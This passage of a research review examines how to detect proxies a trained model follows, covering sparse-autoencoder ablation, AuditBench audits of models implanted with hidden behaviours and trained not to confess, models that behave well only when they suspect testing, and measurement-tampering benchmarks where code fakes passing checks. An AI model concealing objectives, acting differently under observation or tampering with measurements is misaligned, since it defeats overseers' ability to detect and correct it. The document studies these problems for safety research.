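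$$\text{profession}=\frac{a+d}{2},\qquad \text{gender}=\frac{a+(1-d)}{2},$$

and subtracting gives $d=\text{profession}-\text{gender}+0.5$. The original classifier went with gender in about three quarters of the disagreement cases. With the 55 features off, it went with profession in more than four fifths of them.

The oracle is a classifier trained on correctly labelled balanced data. SHIFT with retraining matched its overall accuracy without using any labelled disagreement cases. For the "skylines", the researchers used the balanced labels to pick the 55 features, or the 55 neurons, that contributed most to gender accuracy.

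### What the weights contributed and what the labels contributed

Causal weights alone could not have produced this result, because they only show which features the classifier uses. On the ambiguous set, a feature for "she" and a feature for hospital work both help the classifier give the correct label, so both have large weights with the same sign. Turning off all 67 features would have removed the goal along with the proxy, so the person had to decide which ones the classifier should use.

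The weights made the person's job possible, because each layer of the model had three dictionaries of 32,768 features, or nearly 100,000 in total, far too many to read. The weights also showed that this classifier's decisions depended on gender features. Reading the features could not have shown that, because any competent language model has features for gender, and finding them in Pythia-70M doesn't show whether the classifier built on top of it uses them.

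The feature skyline gives some idea of how good the human labels were. It used the data that SHIFT does without, and it reached the same profession accuracy. SHIFT did better on the worst group, but the two did almost equally well across all disagreement cases, so the difference comes from how evenly the errors were split between male nurses and female professors. The skyline is not an upper limit, despite its name, because it picked features only for their effect on gender accuracy and ignored their other effects.

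The choice of unit also mattered. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them, and so had no basis for deciding which to remove. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose, the neuron skyline got only about half of the disagreement cases right, presumably because removing enough neurons to get rid of gender removes other information too.

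The result is less general than it looks, for two reasons. First, the researchers had built gender into the data as the proxy, so they knew what they might find. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, and an outsider would almost certainly have noticed gender when 55 of the 67 features pointed to it, but might miss a proxy that accounted for only two. Second, the experiment had only one classifier to judge, whereas Marks's problem has a pair. He expects the task to be harder without a good classifier for comparison. Having only one classifier also means that the experiment gives no estimate of how often a person would wrongly flag a sound one.

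### Where the labels came from

The hard form of the problem rules out disagreement cases, but the passages that the person read in the experiment may have included some. They came from the Pile, a large general text corpus that has male nurses and female professors in it. If a feature is active on "she" in stories about engineers as well as nurses, the person can recognise it as a gender feature because the text breaks the correlation between gender and profession. On this view, SHIFT solved something closer to the relaxed form of the problem.

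Marks replied that he strongly expected the labels to be about as good if the person had read only ambiguous biographies. Some features are active on female pronouns and nothing else, and a reader would notice that in biographies of nurses too. The reader could not strictly rule out that such a feature is active only on female pronouns that refer to nurses, but Marks considers that hypothesis a bit crazy. He concedes that similar hypotheses may be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

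This is a prediction, but it seems reasonable for this dataset. "She" and "nurse" are different words, so a feature that responds to only one of them shows up even when every nurse is a woman. The reply doesn't apply to the dictionaries, which were also trained on the Pile. An SAE trained only on the ambiguous biographies might have merged some gender and profession features, leaving fewer separate features for a person to label.

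Marks's rules explicitly allow general text, so using it doesn't break them, but relying on it limits where the method applies. Someone investigating a classifier built on a language model can usually get text from outside the task. There is no wider corpus for the CoinRun agent, and levels built with the coin away from the wall would be disagreement cases.

### Replacing the person, and gaps in the dictionary

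Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs by replacing the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model receives the five passages that most activate a feature and the five words the feature most promotes, then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept. Even after the researchers refined the instructions on 60 hand-labelled examples, agreement with human labels was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model tended to miss related features.

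The benchmark score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

$$S=\frac{A_{\rm ablated}-A_{\rm original}}{A_{\rm oracle}-A_{\rm original}}.$$

By this measure, the 2024 experiment scores $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)$, or 0.86, before retraining. Karvonen and colleagues found that newer SAE designs, including those that keep only the $k$ largest activations, clearly outperformed the standard design. They also found that one good SAE at a single layer could replace the many that the original experiment used.

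They also report that scores with and without the language model's filter correlate at 0.81. But even the quick version of the benchmark, which skips the filter, chooses its features with a probe trained to predict gender, so somebody must already have named the proxy and supplied labels for it. This is fine for comparing SAEs, but it doesn't help an investigator who doesn't know what the proxy is.

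Scores on this benchmark can be very low. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) ablated the 20 features most related to gender in one layer of Pythia-70M. Their best method combined eight SAEs, each trained on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct, and scored 0.066 for professors and nurses and 0.013 for architects and journalists. A single larger SAE scored 0.047 and 0.006. The 2024 experiment scored 0.86 on the same model, but it covered every layer and removed 55 features. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the features of several SAEs can overlap, in which case removing 20 leaves near-copies in place. A low score is weak evidence about whether the classifier uses gender, but it does show that removing a few gender features can leave the classifier's behavior almost unchanged.

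A dictionary can also lack the relevant features. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), Muhamed, Diab and Smith cut the Pythia-70M dictionaries to an eighth of their width and repeated the experiment. After ablation, profession accuracy was 80.5%, gender accuracy stayed at 68.2%, and worst-group accuracy was only 48.6%. Retraining the output layer had raised profession accuracy by nearly five points in the original 2024 experiment, but here it left it at 80.0%, with gender accuracy at 68.8%. The output layer presumably kept using the part of the proxy that the narrow dictionaries had missed.

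Muhamed and colleagues' remedy is to specialise the SAE. Starting from five biographies, they retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile and trained the existing dictionaries further on it. This raised worst-group accuracy from 48.6% to 78.8% with the narrow dictionaries and from 76.0% to 88.5% with the full-width ones. They chose which features to ablate by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, and how many to ablate by profession accuracy on held-out data. The 76.0% baseline is identical to the figure Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, so part of the full-width gain may come from the labels. After retraining, the gap was half a percentage point.

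### Larger models and simpler methods

Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the biographies task on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which ranks features without interventions. It fits a sparse linear regression from the SAE features at one layer to the label and ranks them by the size of their coefficients. A person then picks out the gender features, as in SHIFT.

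Two further methods are simpler baselines. Concept bottleneck probing compares the model's activations with vectors for a list of concepts and trains a classifier on the similarities alone, so it needs no SAE. Sparse probing trains a linear classifier on SAE features, with the irrelevant ones set to zero. Each cell gives profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
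|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Sparse probing | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |

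SHIFT without retraining worked poorly as a repair on the larger models. On Gemma-2-2B it raised profession accuracy by about three points. Gender accuracy fell from 79.5% to 51.6%, which is close to chance, so the person had found the right features and removing them stopped the classifier from using gender. The original output layer had probably learned to rely on the gender features and gave too little weight to the profession features, since retraining on the same ambiguous data raised profession accuracy to 94.2%. The method for finding the gender features therefore carried over to larger models better than the one-step repair did. The Pythia-70M figures for SHIFT match those in the 2024 paper to the last decimal, so they don't count as a replication.

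CircuitLasso did about as well as SHIFT or slightly better, and on Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds compared with 908 for SHIFT, excluding the time for human interpretation. Yin and colleagues feed the edited features straight into the regression they have just fitted, so the regression is the classifier. Because it is linear, zeroing a feature changes the score by exactly its coefficient times its value. The coefficients are therefore causal weights for that last step, obtained without running any interventions. They would not show how a feature in an early layer affects a decision several layers later, so the result does not establish that the causal part of SHIFT is dispensable.

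The simpler baselines are a more serious challenge. On both Gemma models, they clearly beat the version of SHIFT without retraining. With retraining, SHIFT beat them in profession accuracy by about four points on the smaller model and one or two on the larger, but its worst-group accuracy on the larger model was slightly below theirs. Someone who only wants a classifier that ignores gender has little reason to compute causal weights. But concept bottleneck probing builds a new classifier and doesn't explain what the old one was doing.

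Doubts about SAEs extend beyond this task. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models cited in *Position* (2026), states in its title that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Steering a model's outputs in a chosen direction is different from finding out what a classifier relies on, but both depend on a feature having the effect its label suggests.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

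A language model that conceals its objective is a very different case from the biographies. To study it, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour and then test whether investigators who haven't been told about it can find it. Marks led an audit of this kind in 2025 and also worked on its larger successor, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* takes two prompting techniques from the earlier audit, along with a method of implanting behaviours by training on documents that describe them.

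AuditBench consists of 56 models with 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour through either descriptive documents or example conversations, then trained the models not to confess when asked. The investigator was an agent running on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in each condition it had one additional tool. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the implanted behaviour.

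With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts for the target. One of these tools has the target continue raw text outside the chat format, which may reveal behavior that its chat replies conceal. This tool raised success to 58.0%. Tools that use the network's internals helped much less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder of two kinds of training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

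These results are discouraging for anyone hoping that features will expose a hidden goal, but they don't test Marks's method. The SAE tool ran the target on 50 generic prompts, discarded word positions where the features had no common theme, and listed the top 50 features at each remaining position. It didn't measure how much any feature changed an output, which is how the biographies experiment reduced a huge dictionary to 67 candidates. Prompts unrelated to a model's secret loyalty may also never activate the feature for it.

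Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which surfaced accurate evidence when tested separately often failed to help the agent. This was partly because the agent used them too little, could not distinguish useful evidence from noise, or didn't form a hypothesis from what it saw. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same features.

AuditBench also differs from Marks's problem in a way that favours prompting. Its models behave differently from ordinary ones, and the researchers checked that every implanted behaviour appeared in scenarios designed to draw it out, so an investigator who finds the right prompt will see it. Marks assumed that no such prompt was available. How much anyone needs to examine the internals of real systems depends on how often that assumption holds for them.

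## The view that better data and behavioural tests should do the work

It is easy to make a revealing input for the CoinRun agent. A tester puts the coin on a ledge halfway through the level and watches where the agent goes. The test doesn't require finding or labelling features, and people can understand the result without knowing what those steps involve. Such levels can also be added to the training set, where an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, which provides a signal for reinforcement learning to change the policy. Ablating a proxy can remove a bad influence, but it can't teach the agent to go for coins if the agent never learned to.

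Ordinary machine learning takes a set of inputs and a way of scoring outputs, such as labels or a reward, and produces a model that scores well. The general argument is that if people can bring out a problem and recognise it, they already have both the inputs and the scoring, and training on them will probably work at least as well as editing the network's internals. For example, people can write prompts that invite flattery and give low scores to the flattering replies. Some researchers who study internals accept this argument and look for uses of their methods where either the inputs or the scoring is missing. The biographies experiment also fits the argument, since training on balanced, correctly labelled data worked at least as well as SHIFT.

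### Evidence that other people will accept

A developer who suspects that an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims nobody intended, may have to take expensive action, such as withdrawing the system. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will probably take such action only if the evidence rests at least partly on behaviour that many of them can understand.

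In its main example, developers train an add-on to a model to report honestly what the model expects to happen. The add-on reports that a proposed action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Nobody can see how the action would lead to them, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that this would persuade the people who have to decide, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method. It has the same doubt about a probe for deception that gives a high reading at a suspicious moment.

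This is a prediction about people, and no experiment backs it. It also doesn't bear on whether the add-on is right, since a causal weight could correctly identify a proxy and still leave a sceptical manager unconvinced. Redwood Research does think a mixture of internal and behavioural evidence could work, such as internal reasoning that looks malign and also predicts what the system later does.

### How many disagreement cases are enough

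Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin's position was random during training. Randomising it 2% of the time, the smallest nonzero share they tried, greatly reduced the failure, and higher shares reduced it further. They separately counted how often an agent died or got stuck, so that they would not mistake a loss of skill for a change of goal.

Their maze experiment was less encouraging. The cheese had always been in the top right corner. They now placed it at random within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region step by step. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Many of the training mazes already contradicted the rule "go to the corner". But varied data only works against proxies that fail on it, and these mazes presumably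 gave much less evidence against "go to roughly that part of the maze", which remained a good rule.

Adding the right data late may also work less well than having it from the start. Brown and Young found that when an agent trains on one target and then another that shares a feature with it, the agent comes to value the shared feature more. It values the second target's other feature much less than it would have without the overlap. They explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the target's total reaches a fixed level.

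Suppose training stops adding value once a target's features total 2, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. Red rings then start at 1 because the agent already values red, so training on them adds only 0.5 each to "red" and "ring". If the second target were a black ring instead, "ring" would reach 1. If red is the proxy and ring is the goal, training on red rings strengthens both equally until their total reaches 2. To favour the goal, the new data has to include rings that aren't red.

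The full model has 57 parameters shared across 298 agents. Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in a single stage, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. If something similar worked outside toy mazes, developers could use it to choose which disagreement cases to build before training anything.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training maximizes the average return, so it can produce a policy that follows a proxy when the proxy and the intended goal rarely disagree. If they disagree in 1% of levels and returns run from 0 to 1, following the proxy everywhere lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

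Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing what training optimizes. They use *regret*, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible policy in a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected return. With the coin at the wall, a right-running policy has a regret of 0. With the coin on a ledge that it runs past, its regret is 1. *Minimax expected regret* training looks for the policy with the smallest regret under the least favourable mix of levels $\Lambda$:

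$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This can be pictured as a game in which an adversary chooses levels to maximize the policy's regret and the policy trains on those levels. As long as the policy ignores the coin, the adversary maximizes regret by choosing levels where the coin is away from the wall. Such levels can then make up nearly all of the training, though they were only 1% of the original set. The proxy policy's worst-case regret is 1, whereas its average loss under ordinary training is at most 0.01.

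This provably works because the policy's regret after deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret, which training has brought to within some $\varepsilon$ of the smallest that any policy can achieve. That smallest value is zero, because a policy that can tell which level it is in could in principle play every level optimally. The trained policy's return after deployment is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, however common disagreement cases are there.

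Using regret instead of low return matters because some levels give every policy a low return. An adversary that selected levels only for low return could wall off the coin, and no policy would learn anything from that level. Regret there is zero, since no policy could have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to maximise worst-case return can leave the wrong goal in place when some levels offer little return to any policy.

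The attraction of the method is that nobody has to know what the proxy is or which levels expose it. But the theorem needs several other things:

- Training must be able to run the disagreement cases once the adversary finds them, and the levels met after deployment must be among those the adversary can choose.
- The reward must be correct in those levels.
- The adversary must find the worst levels. If it falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
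- The policy must be able to observe the level fully. If it can't, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee loosens by that amount.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small mazes. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and there are usually more chests than keys. Disagreement cases made up between zero and 10% of the underlying set of levels, and 100% in a further comparison. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% disagreement cases to learn the right goal in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply generally.

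They compared this with two regret-based methods. The simpler one stores the levels with the highest estimated regret so far and replays them. The other also makes random edits to the stored levels, though in the main experiments no edit could turn an ambiguous level into a disagreement case. Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus its current average return. The idealised estimate subtracts the same average from the best possible return, which a program calculates by solving the maze.

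In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were disagreement cases, and some did so with fewer. The editing method with the idealised estimate worked in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. When its edits could create disagreement cases, the editing method could prevent the failure even if the original set had none.

The practical estimate of regret was less reliable. In the key maze, the editing method that used it did worse than ordinary training. The disagreement cases there have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high score by luck. The highest return so far is therefore well below the best possible one, which makes the policy's estimated regret low, and the adversary neglects the levels that would have corrected the policy. The best results came from solving every maze exactly, which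 isn't possible for most real tasks, so the experiments support the principle better than they support any method available now.

### Correlations that an agent's habits create

In CoinRun, the experimenters built the correlation into the levels, but *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent can also create one through its own behaviour. In the paper's Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. At first it has to remember the signal. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, it can choose the goal from its location alone and forget the signal without doing any worse.

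To test for this, the researchers modified the maze with a patch of ice that slides the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, at first improved on both the ordinary and icy mazes. After they settled on their preferred paths, their performance on ice got worse while their training performance stayed high.

Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*, and define it with the *do*-operator. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the situation $s$ that the policy keeps track of, for example its location only. Policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some situation and action $a$,

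$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives at $\Phi(s)$ by following its policy. On the right, someone sets $\Phi(s)$ directly and considers every situation that shares it, including those the policy never visits. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path always gets $+1$. An agent placed at the green goal gets $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the signal. The intervention here is on the agent's situation, whereas the interventions described earlier were on activations.

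Broader data helps, but more data from the same policy doesn't, because every new episode repeats the correlation. DQN, which also learns from stored experience of its earlier policies, kept performing well on ice when it stored 100,000 steps, but not when it stored only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the T-Maze. Similar noise was not enough in another maze, where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door. Too much noise can change which policy is best, and some real systems cannot safely act at random. Suau and colleagues say they have no complete solution.

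A partial one may already be part of common training methods. Methods that adjust a policy directly make an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out. They can measure this by the expected return $Q$ after taking the action, or by the *advantage*, which is $Q$ minus the average return from that situation. Researchers normally use the advantage because it reduces random variation in the updates. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proves that it also reduces the influence of habits:

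$$A_{\Phi}(s,a)=\big(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big).$$

$P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ is how often this situation and action occur among all those that look the same to the policy, and $\tilde Q$ is the average return of the others. The first factor is smaller when the case is more routine.

In the maze with the key, the agent always starts near the key during training, so it has almost always collected it by the time it is next to the door. Suppose it chooses the best action 90% of the time and keeps track only of its location. Moving towards the door with the key has a $Q$ of 1 and an advantage of 0.006. Without the key, the same move has a $Q$ of 0 and an advantage of −0.994. If the agent learns from $Q$, each routine success produces a large update and the rare failure produces none. If it learns from the advantage, the rare failure produces by far the larger update, in the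 opposite direction from the successes.

In three small mazes, with ten runs of each set-up, agents trained on advantages did well both in training and when forced off their usual paths, while agents trained on $Q$ did well only in training. This seems to contradict the 2023 result, since PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suggests that the usual rescaling of advantages in each batch cancels the effect, and agents trained with rescaling did fail again. He makes no claim about more complex tasks and stresses that advantages don't guarantee a policy based on the right causes. Giving rare cases more weight also doesn't help if they never occur, as in the original CoinRun levels.

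Suau also tested what the T-Maze agents relied on, without interpreting any internal feature. He gave each network the same history twice, the second time with the colour signal flipped, and compared its action probabilities. The agents trained on $Q$ had learned to ignore the signal almost everywhere beyond the start. So a causal test can be behavioural, provided the cue is a separate part of the input that the tester can change.

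### What one agent's choice says about the next

Even a clear test result applies only to the policy that was tested. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the agent that had learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that the original comparison was uneven because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish about half of the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

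They therefore built simpler mazes with pure colours and no dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They measured preference by which object the agent reached first. An agent steps on an object it isn't seeking about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

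The first 100 agents trained on yellow lines and differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in 2022, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how the agent receives colour. It gets each picture as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training favours neither. On a plain black background, agents choosing between a red line and a green one split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. This choice explained 56% of the variation in their choice between the gem and a red line, so the channel accounts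 for much, but not all, of the behaviour.

This qualifies the claim that a disagreement case shows what a policy follows, because the case shows only which of two outputs the policy gives. The gem and the red line were meant to separate colour from shape, but they could not distinguish the rule "go to yellow things" from "go to whatever is bright in the red channel". The researchers told these rules apart by behavioural testing alone, using other pairs of objects, but they needed many variations and agents that took little compute.

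A few agents also differed from all the rest. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Developers cannot retrain a frontier model 512 times to learn how typical its preferences are, so they have to test the model they intend to use. They also have to measure causal weights in that model, because the weights describe only the network in which they were measured.

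### When nobody can build or judge the case

The behavioural approach requires an overseer to think of a case where the intended goal and the proxy disagree, build it, and know the right answer. Minimax regret helps with the first step because an adversary searches for the case, but it assumes the overseer can do the other two.

A test case can be easy to think of but hard to build. If every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another, a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the hospital. Separating the two would require X-rays of sick patients at the second hospital, which could mean moving them there. It is harder to test a model that behaves well until it is certain that it has a real opportunity to do harm. Testers can stage such an opportunity, but if the model spots signs of the staging, its good behaviour is very weak evidence of what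 it would do in a real one. For the vault cameras, people can obtain the recording but lack a correct label to test or train with.

Internal tests have the most to add in these situations. An investigator could check whether the X-ray classifier's output depends on features that identify the hospital, without moving any patients, much as SHIFT did for gender. For the model that behaves well until it is certain it is not being tested, an investigator who had found a feature for "this is a test" could set it to its off value and observe the model's behaviour, in place of building an input that nobody can build. The result would be only as trustworthy as the feature's label, and a sceptic could object that no real input puts the network in that state.

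Redwood Research would rather investigators use internal methods to find an ordinary input on which the system visibly misbehaves. If a causal weight suggests that the hospital matters, the investigator can use it to choose which few X-rays to obtain, and anyone can check the classifier's answers on those. Redwood Research warns against searching too hard, because with enough optimization an investigator may be able to make any model look misaligned. It also sees a use for detectors that convince only the developers, who could tighten their precautions or test remedies against the detector. Such a detector must need few enough resources, and be robust enough, to use repeatedly.

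## The view that the difference may not be recoverable

An investigator checking whether an X-ray classifier relies on the hospital should easily recognise a hospital feature, as with gender in the biographies experiment. But for some goals and proxies, people may be unable to tell which feature represents the goal and which the proxy, even when they know every causal weight. A network's output might also arise in two quite different ways that no efficient procedure can tell apart, and better labels would not help then either. The evidence for these two possible problems is very different.

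### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks raised the first worry about his own method. He imagines two classifiers of factual statements, both built on a language model that knows more than the smartest people. One labels each statement by whether it is true, as far as the model can tell. The other labels it by whether smart humans think it is true. On easy statements, which people can check, the two always agree. If SAEs capture everything relevant, which he grants only for the sake of argument, Marks expects an investigator could list the features each classifier uses and measure their causal weights. But he expects the investigator to fail completely at the next step, deciding which of those features a good classifier should use.

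Suppose the tests show that one classifier depends on feature A and the other on feature B. A person labels A by reading statements on which it is active. The easy statements are both true and believed, and B is active on them too, so they support labeling either feature "true" or "believed". Swapping the labels would not change any activation or causal weight.

Harder statements, on which A and B differ, are only of limited help. The reader can see which feature matches expert opinion, but can infer that the other represents truth only if they already know that these are the only two candidates. The other feature may instead track a popular error, and a reader who can't check the statement can't tell superior knowledge from a mistake. Common misconceptions would help separate "true" from "what most people believe", but not from "what the best-informed people would conclude".

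The difficulty comes from labelling features by the inputs that activate them and the outputs they promote, which amounts to a behavioural test of one small part of the network. Marks sees some merit in the view that features labelled this way are no easier to understand than the model's behaviour, though he counts SHIFT as evidence against this being true in general. He would like to label features by their role, meaning which other features feed into them and which they feed. For example, a feature for how clever the questioner is would be a warning sign if it influenced the content of the answer and not just the wording. Marks and colleagues have automatically catalogued thousands of feature circuits, but he concedes that they have no good way to judge the catalogue's quality.

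### Eliciting latent knowledge

The example is a version of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report the information it has when people cannot check it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described the problem in 2021 with a story about a diamond in a vault. A system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any plan, and people pick a plan after which the diamond looks safe. Depending on the plan, the diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and put a picture of it in front of the lens.

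A system that predicts the images well probably carries some information about whether the diamond is there, since the two kinds of plan lead to the same image through different events. People could train a second network to read the system's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" But they can check its answers only in cases they understand, where a network that reports the truth and one that predicts what a person watching the screen would say both answer correctly. Reporting the truth is the intended goal and predicting the human answer is the proxy, so the checked examples can't distinguish the two. CoinRun's designers could separate the goal from the proxy by moving the coin, but here nobody can supply the correct answer for a case where the two networks would disagree.

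ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a strategy of finding the normal reason why the predicted images show a diamond in cases without tampering, then testing whether the same reason still explains the image for each new plan. If it doesn't, people can reject the plan without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. This strategy doesn't require anyone to find a feature for truth and avoids the labelling problem, but it needs a way to tell a normal reason from an abnormal one.

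### Tampering with measurements

Marks answers the labelling problem by looking for cases where the feature that only a bad classifier needs is easy to name. In the vault example, that feature represents the cameras, and "camera" is a much easier label to apply than "true".

If the network receives only the video, even a correct classifier has to use the cameras, so finding that a classifier uses them proves nothing. A correct classifier can do without the cameras only if the network's input also describes the actions taken in the vault, so that the classifier can infer from those actions what happened to the diamond.

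Redwood Research's tampering benchmark meets this condition, at least in its vault dataset. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets, each with several measurements that can all be positive even when the desired outcome did not occur. In the simplest dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program. Three print statements check the shine of its contents, their hardness, and whether its description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the program adds a hard rock and rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports a high shine and describes itself as containing a diamond. The robber's code then removes the diamond, and all three checks still pass. In a companion post with the same title, the researchers' best guess is that tampering is the most important and tractable class of ELK problems.

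A detector can train on both trusted examples and untrusted ones, where tampering may have occurred, but it has no access to the true outcomes of the untrusted ones. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random genuine success above a random fake one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Roger and colleagues start from a language model trained to predict the measurements and try several ways of extracting the truth from its activations. One is to train a probe to recognise cases where some checks pass and others fail. Something like tampering may have partly succeeded in these cases, so the probe may also respond to tampering that succeeds completely. Another is to take the average activation on untrusted examples where every measurement is positive, subtract the average on the other untrusted examples, and ablate the resulting direction from the activations. They then train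 a new probe on the trusted examples, hoping that it will have to use the truth once the proxy is removed.

On the vault programs, four techniques beat simple baselines. On a set of stories about AI systems with profit targets, the probe for botched tampering did best, while a probe fitted only to the trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake successes above real ones. The paper is inconsistent about how close the best techniques came to a probe trained on the true outcomes. According to the discussion, they almost matched it on these two datasets, but in the detailed account of the results, none came close. On the third dataset, the best techniques beat the baselines but fell clearly short of that probe. On the fourth, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is really correct, no technique beat the baselines.

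The datasets may explain some of the failures. Roger and colleagues argue that tampering should be easier to detect than arbitrary hidden knowledge, because failed attempts may leave traces and because tampered measurements agree for a different reason than honest ones. Neither signal exists with a single yes-or-no measurement, and the last two datasets contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence. Roger and colleagues still expect their simple techniques to fail seriously in some central cases of tampering.

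These experiments don't quite test Marks's proposal, because Roger and colleagues did not look for features that represent the measurements and check whether a classifier's output depended on them. In 2024 Marks named the benchmark as a good challenge for interpretability, but a later result on it used a different approach. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree on some new, unlabelled inputs.

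Given two classifiers, 1,000 unlabelled inputs and the assumption that goal and proxy disagree on at least 10% of them, the method picks the 50 inputs on which the first classifier leans most towards "no" and the second towards "yes", and another 50 with the roles reversed. It trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those, then picks again. Across six image and text datasets, a version that assumed at least 50% disagreement did best when that was true and poorly when disagreement was rarer. On the tampering benchmark, Daniels and colleagues report competitive performance without using any measurements from the untrusted examples.

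The method produces candidates but doesn't determine which one is the goal. Daniels and colleagues would choose among them using a few correct labels from the new situation. This is progress if people can open the vault a few times, because one reliable answer on a case where the candidates disagree can eliminate one of them. When the candidates are truth and expert opinion, people may be unable to make even one such check.

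### Two mechanisms with the same output

The second worry is about computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether a network could produce the same output by two clearly different mechanisms when no fast procedure can tell which one produced it on a given input. The best example its author found comes from number theory.

The Fermat test is a quick check of whether a whole number $n$ is prime. Choose a random positive whole number $a$ smaller than $n$, and find the remainder when you divide $a^n$ by $n$. The number passes if the remainder is $a$:

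$$a^n\equiv a \pmod n.$$

Primes pass for every $a$. Most composite numbers soon fail. The number 15 passes with $a=4$ but fails with $a=2$, because $2^{15}$ leaves a remainder of 8. A few composites, the *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561=3\times11\times17$.

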